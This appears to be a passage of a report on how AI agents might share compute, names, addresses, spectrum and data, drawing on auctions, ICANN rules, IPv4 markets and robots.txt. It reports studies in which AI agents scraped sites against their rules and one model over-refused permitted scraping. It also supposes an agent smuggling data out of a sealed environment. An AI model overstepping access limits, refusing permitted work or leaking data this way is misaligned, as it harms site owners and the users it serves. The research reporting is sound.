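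These users were researchers with other work to do. An agent that could read the auction's code and simulate thousands of bids would probably find such loopholes sooner.

A market can also show administrators which teams can easily move between computing clusters. Administrators who set quotas themselves have to find this out separately. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from well before the current generation of agents, in which Google's engineering teams traded long-term quotas. Teams bid for bundles of resources, such as processors and memory in the same place. A program then raised the price of each scarce resource until demand no longer exceeded supply. Starting prices depended on how busy each cluster was. Many teams moved to quieter clusters, while others paid a large premium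 to stay, which suggests that moving would have cost them more.

### Amazon's move away from bidding

In December 2009, Amazon began selling spare computing capacity by bid, as *spot instances*. A customer named the highest hourly price it would pay, but was charged the current spot price. If the spot price rose above the customer's limit, Amazon shut the machine down. A customer could therefore hold a machine for days and still lose it at any moment, so it made sense to save work often.

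In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2011), Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded from published price histories that these prices were usually not market-driven. Most of the time, Amazon seemed to be drawing them at random from a narrow range, using a hidden minimum price. Amazon had not disclosed its method, so the researchers inferred this from the pattern of prices. If they were right, the prices carried little of the information about demand that Miller and Drexler valued, and a program that postponed work because the price was high often did so for no good reason.

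In late 2017 Amazon changed the system so that spot prices would move gradually with longer-term supply and demand. Customers no longer had to bid, though they could still set a maximum price. The change made prices more predictable, but Amazon can still take a machine back at two minutes' notice when it needs the capacity.

### Trading bots on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public ledger that also runs programs. It adds transactions in batches called *blocks*, and trading bots compete for the limited space in each one. These bots are much simpler than agents built on language models, but unlike most of the coding agents in the last section, they have rival owners and real money at stake.

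*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes bidding wars between trading bots. When a token sells at different prices on two exchanges, a bot can profit by buying it on one and selling it on the other, but usually only the first bot to do so succeeds. The miners who assembled blocks at the time generally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so bots kept replacing their pending transactions with ones that offered higher fees. A losing bot's transaction often still went into the block, where it failed, cost its owner a fee and took up space that someone else could have used.

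In August 2021 Ethereum introduced a *base fee*, set by a formula, which users must pay for every transaction. The target is a half-full block. After each block, the base fee rises or falls by one eighth of the percentage by which the block was above or below that target. If the base fee is 40 units and a block is three quarters full, which is 50 percent above the target, the next base fee is 40 × (1 + 0.5/8) = 42.5. After a full block it would be 45, and after an empty one 35.

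Users can now see most of the price in advance instead of guessing what others will bid. The formula also limits how fast the price can change, though ten full blocks in a row would still more than triple it.

The base fee determines which transactions get into a block, but not their order, so bots kept competing over the order and new auctions developed to sell it. From 2021, a service called Flashbots let bots send sealed bids for a place in the block, and losers generally paid nothing. Since Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, specialist firms have assembled most blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. In April 2025 Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, began auctioning a fast lane one minute at a time, under the same second-price rule that Spawn used.

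These bots could not take each other's tokens by force because the system protected every holding. Instead, they competed for the one valuable thing the rules had left unassigned. Agents with secure quotas might similarly compete for position in a queue.

### Inference for many agents

Language-model providers face the same choice between prices and shares when many customers use one server. Sheng, Cao and colleagues proposed a fair-share rule in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). The server counts the tokens it has processed for each customer and next serves the waiting customer with the lowest count. When a customer returns after a break, the server raises that customer's count to the lowest among the active customers if it is below that level, so that the customer can't save up unused turns and then crowd out everyone else.

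An agent may call the model dozens of times for one task, and a server that schedules each call separately does not account for how much the agent has already used. *Autellix* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracks each agent program's total use and gives priority to programs that have used little so far. The paper reports 4 to 15 times the throughput of existing systems such as vLLM, a widely used server program, with the same delay. The gain comes mainly from no longer making short programs wait behind long ones.

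Agents don't bid for resources in either system, or in the memory scheduler that Zou and colleagues built. In all three, the scheduler imposes the rule, so the results don't show whether agents would accept it if they had a choice.

### Why administrators often prefer quotas

In 1974 the planners of SUMEX, a computer for medical research at Stanford, were considering a "currency" for computer time. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, suggested dividing users into about three priority classes instead. The top class would start small enough that its members could not overload the machine by themselves.

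Even with a currency, the planners would have had to decide who mattered most, because someone has to set the budgets. In Spawn, administrators negotiated them. In Mirage, most projects started with 1,000 units, while two local users got 2,000. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues say in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that a market forces a community to be explicit about its priorities, which can be uncomfortable.

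Virtual money also has to be managed constantly. Shneidman and colleagues warn that heavy users run out of it, others hoard it or leave the system with it, and newcomers' starting balances cause inflation. Mirage taxed savings above a set level and redistributed the proceeds. Real money would avoid some of these problems, but researchers dislike losing a machine to a colleague with a bigger grant.

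Buyers in an auction must also predict what they will need. Their job may fail if they bid for too little, or a more economical user may outbid them if they bid for too much. Predicting needs would be hard for the coding agents in *AgentCgroup* because their memory use was very uneven. Price swings also make planning harder. An agent with $5 to spend on each slice could afford one at $3 but not the next at $7, whereas a quota would give it the same amount every time.

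Stokely and colleagues think manual quotas work well for small systems of similar machines. But in large and varied systems, administrators cannot learn enough about everyone's needs, so some resources run short while others sit idle.

Bidders may also collude. In the auction with three agents, A pays 5 only because B bids 5. If A pays B 1 to stay out, the price falls to 3, so A saves 1 overall, B gains 1, and the seller loses 2. Spawn had a feature that could have been used this way, which let an application mark its own subtasks as "friendly" so that their bids did not raise the price for one another. Rival applications that managed to mark one another as friendly could have got their slices for nothing, and Waldspurger and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to protect the system from agents that cheat. Under a fixed quota, agents would gain nothing from such an agreement because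 there would be no price to lower.

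## Domain names, internet addresses and radio spectrum

Quotas work best when an administrator knows who the users are. Domain name registries serve anyone who asks, so they use a simpler rule and give each name to whoever asks first. First-come claims also mattered in early radio. Internet address registries long gave addresses to any network that could show a need. Over decades, people have found weak points in these rules, some of them by making bulk claims, which AI agents could also make easily.

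### Domain names

Registrars sell domain names, such as example.com, for a yearly fee, and buyers don't have to show any connection to most names. ICANN, a nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the system.

This rule is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to judge who deserves a name, but it rewards *cybersquatting*, which is registering someone else's trademark to profit from it. It also rewarded bulk claims, because a buyer could return a new name within five days for a full refund. CircleID's *ICANN Sets the Schedule to Kill Domain Tasting* (2008) describes how speculators registered many names, measured the traffic to each, and returned the 99.9 percent that weren't worth paying for. Some registrars also claimed names that people had just looked up, so that those people could not buy them elsewhere.

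ICANN ended most domain tasting by charging registrars for returned names. Each registrar could still return up to 50 names a month for free, or a tenth of its net new registrations if that was greater. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the results.

| Month | Charge for each return above the allowance | Names returned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
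| April 2009 | $6.75 or more at most registries | 58,218 |

Even 20 cents made a big difference because tasters kept so few names. Suppose a speculator registers a million names in a month and keeps 1,000. The first 100 returns are free, so 998,900 incur the charge. At 20 cents each, this adds about $200 to the cost of every name kept, and at $6.75 it adds about $6,700. ICANN's figures have no proper comparison group, but their timing is consistent with the charges reducing tasting. Two registries that introduced the higher charge a month late, .mobi and .asia, had unusually many returns in April 2009.

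Cybersquatting needed a different remedy, since a squatter who wants one valuable name will happily pay for it. According to WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, it created the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999 at the request of the US government. Everyone who registers a name under the policy agrees to it in the contract. The text from ICANN (1999) requires a complainant to prove three things:

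1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Domain names generally go to whoever registers them first, with an exception for trademarks. A baker called Acton who runs her shop's website at acton.com would probably keep the name if a company called Acton Motors filed a complaint, because she has a legitimate interest in it. A complainant who wins can take over the name but gets no damages. In the United States, as Mondaq's *ICANN Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* explains, anyone who wants damages has to sue under a separate law against cybersquatting.

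Use of the policy has levelled off. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports 6,282 cases at WIPO in 2025, a record but only slightly more than the 6,192 in 2023. Decisions by WIPO and Forum, another large provider, fell from 8,244 to 8,236. These counts are weak evidence of how common cybersquatting is, because many trademark owners may never complain.

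In 2026, ICANN accepted applications for new *top-level domains*, the part of an address after the last dot, for the first time since 2012. A successful applicant runs its own registry and can sell names in it. The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled* counts 1,615 applications from 481 applicants, including ten for .agent and seven for .agi. One company, Link Freedom Group, told TechRadar that it had applied for 316 top-level domains (*Want to own a .slop domain?*, 2026). That is almost a fifth of all applications, and would cost about $72 million at the standard fee of $227,000 each.

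ICANN's rules for the 2026 round of new generic top-level domains reflect its experience with speculators. National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026) explains that applicants who withdraw by 27 November get back only 65 percent of the fee, so they lose $79,450 per application. ICANN publishes the applicants' identities. It also bans rivals for the same name from settling privately, as they could in 2012. Such settlements let losers take a share of what the winner pays, which gives people a reason to apply for names they don't want.

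On 17 November, ICANN (2026) opened the applications to public comments and formal objections, which it will accept until 16 March 2027. According to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026), no new domain is expected to go live before the second half of 2027.

### IPv4 addresses

Computers find each other on the internet by numerical addresses. The older system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion. Registries gave blocks of addresses to networks that showed a need for them. The US Department of Defense received several blocks of nearly 17 million addresses each in the internet's earliest days.

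A network had to show need when it applied for addresses, but registries seldom took back those it later stopped using. In *IPv4 Address Markets*, the network researcher Geoff Huston recalls warning in 1994 that poor management of the address pool was a bigger problem than its size. By 2010 about 900 million assigned addresses, nearly a third of the total, were *unadvertised*, meaning their holders had not announced them to the rest of the internet. Some may have been in use on private networks, but many were probably idle.

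The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. Registries came to let holders transfer addresses to one another, usually for money, hoping that the chance to sell would bring idle addresses back into use. The change fits Demsetz's thesis that exclusive rights develop as a resource becomes more valuable.

Huston (2026) finds in *IP Addresses Through 2025* that the market brought unadvertised addresses into use less well than expected. Transfer records since 2012 cover 342 million addresses, about 9 percent of the total, with some counted more than once. The unadvertised pool shrank only to about 800 million in the decade after 2010. The sharpest falls since 2020 came when the Defense Department announced its old blocks in 2021 and when Amazon announced 81 million previously acquired addresses in December 2024. About 16 percent of assigned addresses are still unadvertised.

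Speculation may have made the shortage worse for a time. An IPv4 address cost just under $10 before 2016 and $20 to $25 in 2019. APNIC's *IPv4 address markets* (2021) reports that the price then doubled in a year, from about $27 to $55. Huston thinks Amazon bought early because it expected prices to keep rising, while some holders delayed selling for the same reason. Once the biggest buyers had enough, the price slumped. It averaged $22 in the weeks up to 10 January 2026, and CircleID's *IPv4 market enters 2026 with softer prices but durable demand* (2026) puts the largest blocks at just under $10 an address in February.

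Registries also made new holders wait about two years before transferring addresses, to stop people from getting cheap addresses just to resell them. Huston found that between 2019 and 2021, a noticeable group of holders sold after waiting out the two years. A block of 1,024 addresses would have sold for about $56,000 at December 2021 prices. This practice has almost disappeared, but only because registries have so few addresses left to give out.

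Sharing addresses did more than trading them to relieve the shortage. A home router can use one public address for every device by keeping track of which device opened each connection. More than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion advertised addresses. Engineers also designed a successor, IPv6, with a practically unlimited supply of addresses, but network operators have been slow to adopt it. For agents, making a resource easier to share may sometimes be a better use of effort than improving the rules about who owns it.

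### Radio spectrum

Two nearby radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. When broadcasting began in the United States around 1920, the Commerce Department licensed stations under a 1912 law written for point-to-point messages. Courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the law gave the department no real discretion over licences and no power to assign frequencies. The department stopped trying to regulate broadcasting, and stations moved onto one another's frequencies.

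In the *Oak Leaves* case of 1926, a court then applied something like respect for possession by ordering a newer station to keep at least 50 kilocycles away from an established station's frequency. Within months, Congress replaced this approach with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a commission to grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". When several applicants wanted the same licence, the commission and its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), held hearings to compare the applicants.

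The economist Ronald Coase attacked this system in 1959. Officials said that the government had to allocate frequencies because there were too few for everyone. Coase answered that almost everything is scarce, including land, and that growing wheat and parking cars on the same field would also cause chaos. Exclusive ownership prevents this on land, and could do the same for radio. He also separated the question of what rights a licence should contain from who should get it. The government could define the rights, sell them to the highest bidder, and let the buyers share, divide or resell them. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) traces the idea of selling frequencies back to a 1951 proposal by Leo Herzel, a law student.

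Coase thought that lawmakers had misunderstood the economics. In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) conclude instead from the debates of the 1920s that some lawmakers knew property rights could prevent interference, but feared that a few owners would end up controlling what the public heard. The economist Thomas Hazlett attributes the policy to self-interest, since politicians gained influence over broadcasters and established stations gained protection from new rivals.

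The FCC held its first spectrum auction on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million from ten paging licences. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. Hazlett and his co-authors call the reform a textbook success, although they complain that regulators still restrict how much spectrum is available and what buyers may do with it.

Auctions haven't always put frequencies to use quickly. In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 licences that, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC’s AWS-3 spectrum auction*, bidders had won in a 2014 auction but then defaulted on or withdrawn from. The FCC could not resell them under its general authority to hold auctions, which lapsed in 2023. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, notes that Congress had to authorise this sale separately. Congress has since restored the general authority and told the FCC to sell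 at least 800 megahertz by 2034.

According to the FCC's *Auction 113* (2026), seventeen bidders qualified for the 2026 auction of AWS-3 spectrum and seven won licences. Telco Magazine's *FCC Reaps More Than US$3.5bn From AWS-3 Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that Verizon alone accounted for 88.5 percent of the $3.57 billion in bids. The auction shows that a single rich bidder can dominate a sale, but it is little evidence of who holds the spectrum as a whole.

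Some frequencies have no exclusive holder. Anyone may use Wi-Fi in the *unlicensed* bands if the equipment meets technical rules such as power limits. A Wi-Fi device checks that the channel is clear before it transmits and waits if it is busy, so it behaves as if it were following a possession convention in which each possession lasts a few thousandths of a second. Manufacturers build this behavior in, and low power keeps most conflicts local. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's practical approach supports unlicensed bands as well as auctions, because the services that use these bands are so valuable. Hazlett and his co-authors warn against treating such a commons as if it cost nothing to run. This kind of sharing suits short transmissions that can wait a moment. Among agents, it would suit brief requests to a server better than jobs that need a processor for hours.

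### Lessons for agents that claim at machine speed

An authority backed each of the three regimes. A registry can cancel a domain name, and a government can fine a station that broadcasts without a licence. Even the *Oak Leaves* rule came from a court. So the lessons apply where an operator, a registry or a regulator can refuse or revoke a claim, and they don't show whether agents would follow such rules on their own.

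The evidence is strongest for fees. Charging for abandoned claims nearly eliminated domain tasting, and there is little reason to think that agents would be less sensitive to cost than the speculators were, provided their operators pay the fees. A charge on every claim also works however many identities a claimant uses, whereas a free allowance grows with each identity. Under ICANN's allowance of 50 returns a month, 10,000 agent identities could return 500,000 names a month for free. But fees favour the rich, as the 316 applications from a single company suggest, and an agent with a large budget could outspend a person who wants one name for her own use.

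The evidence for requiring renewal is weaker. Domain names lapse unless their holders pay to renew them, while the Defense Department could leave its old internet addresses unadvertised until 2021, but the two resources differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. A fairly safe extrapolation is that free renewal would release only the claims of agents that had crashed or stopped, because a working agent can renew thousands of claims automatically. Renewal would have to cost something to discourage hoarding. Registries keep returned addresses out of use for months or years so that other networks can update their records. A shorter pause before reassigning an account name might stop agents from sending the new holder data meant for the old one.

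The history of IPv4 is good evidence that a use requirement fails if nobody rechecks compliance. Networks that had shown a need in one decade held idle addresses in the next. The two-year wait before resale did not deter speculators while prices were rising. It is unknown whether continuous checks would work for agents, which can fake activity.

The case for *verified identity* rests mostly on arithmetic, as none of the three regimes offers a before-and-after test of it like the one ICANN's charges provide for fees. In the 1980s the FCC gave out some licences by lottery. If one applicant enters such a lottery under 50 names and 99 others enter once each, that applicant has about a one in three chance of winning instead of one in 100. Using several names would get around fair-share rules in the same way. Someone also has to carry out the checks. John Carr, an internet safety expert quoted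 by The Week, says that ICANN's rules require checks on the real identities of people who buy domain names, but that nobody does them.

*Appeal* seems to work for individual disputes, since WIPO (2026) has handled more than 80,000 cases over 25 years, but it can't keep up with bulk claims. At their 2025 pace, WIPO and Forum would need more than 2,000 years to decide one case for every name that tasters and others returned in June 2008. Automated judges might be faster, though this is speculative, and agents could file complaints as quickly as they make claims. People already misuse the UDRP to try to take names from rightful holders. Isenberg (2025) reports in *Domain Dispute Digest* that panels found such *reverse domain name hijacking* in 1.3 percent of decisions in the second quarter of 2025. Complainants have to pay a filing fee, which probably discourages weak cases, and an appeal system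 for agents would need a similar charge.

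## Data and information, which many can hold at once

A domain name can have only one holder at a time, but any number of agents can hold the same dataset. (A bank balance is also information, but the bank's ledger prevents its holder from spending the same dollar twice.) Agents therefore don't need a rule to decide who gets to use a dataset, though they may need one to make sure that somebody collects it.

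### Copying without taking away

An agent that copies another agent's dataset doesn't break a possession convention, because the other agent still has its data. Both agents then possess the data, so possession can't determine which of them should yield.

Copying may also leave no trace, so the holder may never put up the fight that deters intruders in the hawk-dove game. In the simulations by Flentge and colleagues, by contrast, agents that took sugar from marked cells left those cells empty.

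A holder that discovers its data has been copied has no reliable remedy. An administrator can give a processor back to the agent that lost it, but an agent told to return a dataset can hand over one copy and keep another, and it may already have trained a model on the data.

When data is copied, the first holder still has it but is no longer the only holder. Suppose collecting a dataset takes 8 units of resources, and the dataset is worth 10 units to a sole holder or 7 to each of two holders. A collector that keeps it to itself gains 10 − 8 = 2. If a second agent copies it without spending any resources, that agent gains 7 and the collector ends with 7 − 8 = −1. Copying raises the total gain from 2 to 6, but a collector that expects to be copied won't collect the data, which leaves a total of 0.

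How much harm free copying does depends on what the data cost to collect. The table gives the total gain under three rules.

| Cost of collection | Anyone may copy | Exclusive right, no sales | Exclusive right, copy sold to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 (not collected) | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 (not collected) | 0 (not collected) | 2 |

If collecting the data costs 5, the collector profits even if the data is copied, so an exclusive right without sales only stops the second agent from using it. At 8, the right makes collection worthwhile. At 12, the collector would lose money even as the sole holder, but not if it could sell a copy for between 5 and 7. Allowing sales does at least as well as the other rules at every cost, if the two agents can agree on a price.

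### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Agreeing on a price is harder for information than for a processor hour. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has got it for nothing. A buyer who can't look first may go by the average value of similar information. Suppose half the datasets on offer are worth 7 to a second holder and half are worth 1. The buyer will offer at most 4, so a collector that needs at least 5 from the sale to cover a cost of 12 will not collect the data, even if its dataset would have been worth 7 to the buyer.

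The paradox disappears if the seller keeps an enforceable right over how the information is used. Arrow doubted that any law could secure such a right completely, because using information usually reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other firms. Buyers can also make copies at almost no cost and compete with the seller.

Software agents might be able to avoid the paradox in a way that people can't. A buyer could send an agent to examine the dataset inside a sealed environment and report only whether to buy. The seller would then delete the agent and everything it had learned. Both sides would have to trust whoever ran the environment, and a clever agent might hide some of the data in its report.

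Arrow saw a tradeoff in property rights over information. Once information exists, it is best used when everyone can have it for no more than the cost of sending it, so he counted the difficulty of keeping it exclusive as an advantage at that stage. But if information is free, nobody has a reason to pay for research. Property rights provide that reason, though the better they work, the fewer people use the results. He noted that an ideal socialist economy would reward inventors without charging users. Someone would then have to decide which inventions or datasets to reward.

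### Firms or consumers as owners

Much valuable data describes people who did not set out to collect it, such as drivers whose cars record their journeys. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) compares an economy in which firms own such data with one in which consumers do. Firms that own the data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will replace them. Consumers who own it weigh their privacy against what they can earn by selling it to many firms, and the outcome can be close to the best possible.

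In the earlier dataset example, a firm that sells a copy loses 3 of its own value and can charge up to 7, so it should sell. Suppose that spreading the data also gives a newcomer an even chance of taking over the firm's business, which is worth another 10. The firm now expects to lose 3 + 5 = 8 by selling, which is more than the 7 it can charge, so it keeps the data. The 5 isn't a loss to the economy, because the newcomer would gain what the firm lost.

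Customers have less reason to care which firm survives. Suppose they own the data and value the loss of privacy at 2 for each firm that has it. Selling to one firm for 10 leaves them with 8. Selling to two firms for 7 each leaves them with 10, so they sell to both.

This arrangement might make products more expensive. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti point out that Tesla buyers now give the company exclusive rights to their data as part of what they pay for the car. If they owned the data, the car would cost more, though fees from several firms for using the data could make up the difference. Splitting ownership among millions of drivers probably wouldn't create an anticommons. A training set loses almost nothing if one driver refuses, so no single owner could block its use.

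The result comes from a theoretical model in which data improves products, as training data improves a self-driving car. Jones and Tonetti deliberately left out other uses, such as charging each customer a different price. A customer has good reason to want few firms to hold data that helps sellers find out the most she will pay. The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects more generally that the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry.

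### Selling access instead of copies

Data holders can't control copies that are already out, so they mostly control access. They issue credentials so that only customers with a key can send queries. They put the data behind an access point, such as a website's server, which can refuse a request or limit how much anyone takes. They also sell up-to-date access, since a price feed may be worth nothing tomorrow and a customer who copies it still has to come back for new data. Their contracts forbid buyers to pass the data on, but don't bind a stranger who finds a copy elsewhere.

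Credentials give agents that want the same data a reason to pose as one. If a hundred agents want a dataset, a single paying account can fetch it and share it with the rest. Fair-share rules have the opposite weakness, because they reward an agent for posing as several.

### Web crawlers and robots.txt

The web is one place to observe whether software respects a holder's wishes about information. A website can list in a file called *robots.txt* which pages automated visitors may read, but the file can't stop a program from reading the others. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker describe a bargain that held for 30 years, in which search engines read the pages and sent visitors in return. (Lee and Becker write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers.) Few sites wanted to keep search engines out, so search engines lost little by obeying the file.

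AI companies send few visitors back to the sites they crawl. TollBit, a company that charges crawlers on publishers' behalf, reported one human visit for every 179 visits by AI programs to European sites, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026). Many sites have responded by prohibiting AI crawling. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the training collections studied.

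Compliance has apparently worsened since. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 percent of AI requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3 percent. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30 percent, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. TollBit profits from concern about crawlers, and its figures can rise even if no crawler changes its behaviour, because each new prohibition turns previously allowed requests into violations.

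Some of the disagreement is about whether robots.txt applies when a program fetches a page because a user asked a question. OpenAI says that it "may not apply" in that case. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Google take a similar position, while Anthropic says that all its programs respect the file.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) checked such claims on their own websites. They asked AI services questions about test pages and logged every request that followed. Anthropic's program had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 percent of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers found no request for it that they could trace to xAI's program, which presents itself as an ordinary browser. The test sites allowed every crawler on every page,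 so the experiment could not show whether Anthropic's program would obey a prohibition.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey websites' rules against scraping. Six agents were given a tool for fetching web pages and told to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit it. With no further instructions, five agents almost never refrained, while Grok refrained on 11 percent of sites. When told to comply with the site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40.1 percent of the time. Pasting the rules into the prompt raised compliance above 70 percent for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Qwen3 Max stayed at 2.9 percent.

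These rates can understate how well agents follow robots.txt, because 1,024 of the sites prohibited scraping only in their terms of service. An agent that followed robots.txt would still have broken the rules of all 1,024. The 180 people Imperial and colleagues tested complied about as rarely as the agents.

Claude's results also suggest that restraint can depend more on the tool than on the model. Anthropic's own fetching program routinely reads robots.txt, but when Claude was given a plain fetching tool and a neutral prompt, it ignored nearly every prohibition. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7 percent of the sites that prohibit scraping, but it also refused to scrape 98.5 percent of the sites that don't, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request.

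### Blocking and paid crawling

Site owners who don't trust crawlers to obey their rules can set their servers to refuse them. Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that, for new domains, one large network now also blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements. Advertisements are a sign that the owner wants people to see the page.

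Crawlers can easily evade a ban list by changing their names. According to Digiday, the publisher People Inc. blocked about 2,100 named programs until it switched to blocking everything except an approved list, which raised the number to over 30,000. The most persistent scrapers then pretend to be Google's crawler or a human reader, and finally use home internet connections, where People Inc. can stop only some of them. Lindsay Van Kirk, a People Inc. executive, thinks even imperfect blocking helps because it raises the cost of scraping until a contract looks cheaper. In terms of the contest models, such blocking makes attack less effective relative to defence.

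Sites that can block crawlers can also charge them for access. Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (2026) describes Cloudflare's system for doing this, which serves the page to crawlers that signal willingness to pay and sends others a "402 Payment Required" response with a price. Amazon added a similar feature to its web firewall in June 2026.

Copying also undermines a fee for each fetch. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer different users' questions from the same stored copy of a page, sometimes for a day or more. If a site charges one cent per fetch and 500 users get answers from that copy, the site still earns one cent. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* reports that paid crawling was still in closed testing in mid-2026, when Cloudflare began moving toward payment for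 each use. But the site can't count uses, because they happen on the AI company's computers.

It is too early to tell how well paid access funds the collection of information. In *Content IndependenceDay, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work for Cloudflare, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and say blocking has given publishers leverage. The count starts two years before Cloudflare began blocking by default, so it doesn't establish how many deals resulted from that change. They also think licensing is unlikely to replace all the income that publishers have lost. A publisher's leverage also depends on having something that AI companies can't get elsewhere, such as a local newspaper's knowledge of the restaurants in its town.

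Keeping crawlers out can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### Stating preferences in a standard form

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a more precise way for site owners to state what they allow. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two kinds of use, training AI models and search. A site owner who wants to appear in search results but not have the site used for training would publish "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies.

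Neither category covers an agent that reads a page to answer a user's question, because that isn't training and the definition of search excludes summaries. Unless the group adds another category, a site couldn't use this vocabulary to accept or refuse the kind of visit that Chen and colleagues measured.

The group had aimed to finish in August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, but the draft of 19 August still carries a warning that its contents lack consensus. An earlier attempt to settle the text also failed. Even a finished standard would let each recipient decide whether to follow a preference, unless a law or contract requires it. It would make the convention clearer for crawlers that want to comply, but would give the others no new reason to.

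### Access rights in the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, by contrast, gives users of connected products such as cars and farm machines rights to access and use the data from those products, without declaring anyone the owner. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025. A farmer can get her tractor's data free of charge and have the manufacturer pass it to a repair firm, which may have to pay reasonable compensation. The manufacturer needs a contract with her to use data that isn't personal.

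This gives the farmer some of the control that Jones and Tonetti would give consumers, and it limits a manufacturer's power to hoard data. However, neither she nor the repair firm may use the data to develop a competing tractor. The restriction preserves the manufacturer's incentive to build machines that collect data, but it also rules out one of the uses that a manufacturer afraid of being replaced would most want to prevent.

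## Money, accounts and legal title

Under US law, money in a bank account that an AI agent controls still belongs to the person or company that holds the account, usually the agent's operator. Creditors also have to seek payment from a person or company, because an agent cannot legally owe anything.

### Who owns what an agent holds

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that US law puts natural persons at the top of every chain of ownership. A company can own another company, but Delaware, for example, requires every corporate director to be human.

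An agent might be able to control assets through a company that has no members. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has pointed out that someone could form a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company without members. Under a model statute, such a company dissolves after 90 days, but the operating agreement may be able to override that limit. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever period the agreement sets. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a company could lawfully continue. Even if it could, the company would own the assets, and the agent would only control the company.

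Several US states have passed laws to keep agents from gaining legal capacity. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) enacted laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but in June The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending.

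A pending Ohio bill is the most explicit about property. It would forbid an AI system to own property, lead a business or bear liability, among other things (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). In California, since January 2026, anyone whom a victim sues for developing, modifying or using a harmful AI system cannot argue in defence that the system acted autonomously (National Law Review, 2026, *U.S. AI Law*).

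### How a key controls money

If digital money were just a file, an agent with $100 could send copies to two sellers and spend it twice. A ledger prevents this by recording balances. If the agent orders two payments of $100, the first one processed reduces the balance to zero and the second fails. A bank keeps its own ledger, while on a public ledger such as Ethereum, many computers keep copies and agree on the order of payments.

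To move money on a public ledger, the holder signs an order with a secret number called a *private key*. The computers that run the ledger check the signature, but not who or what produced it, so a program can spend as easily as a person. Fagan cites Bayern's argument that banks could work this way too, since an account needs a passcode to function but not an owner's name.

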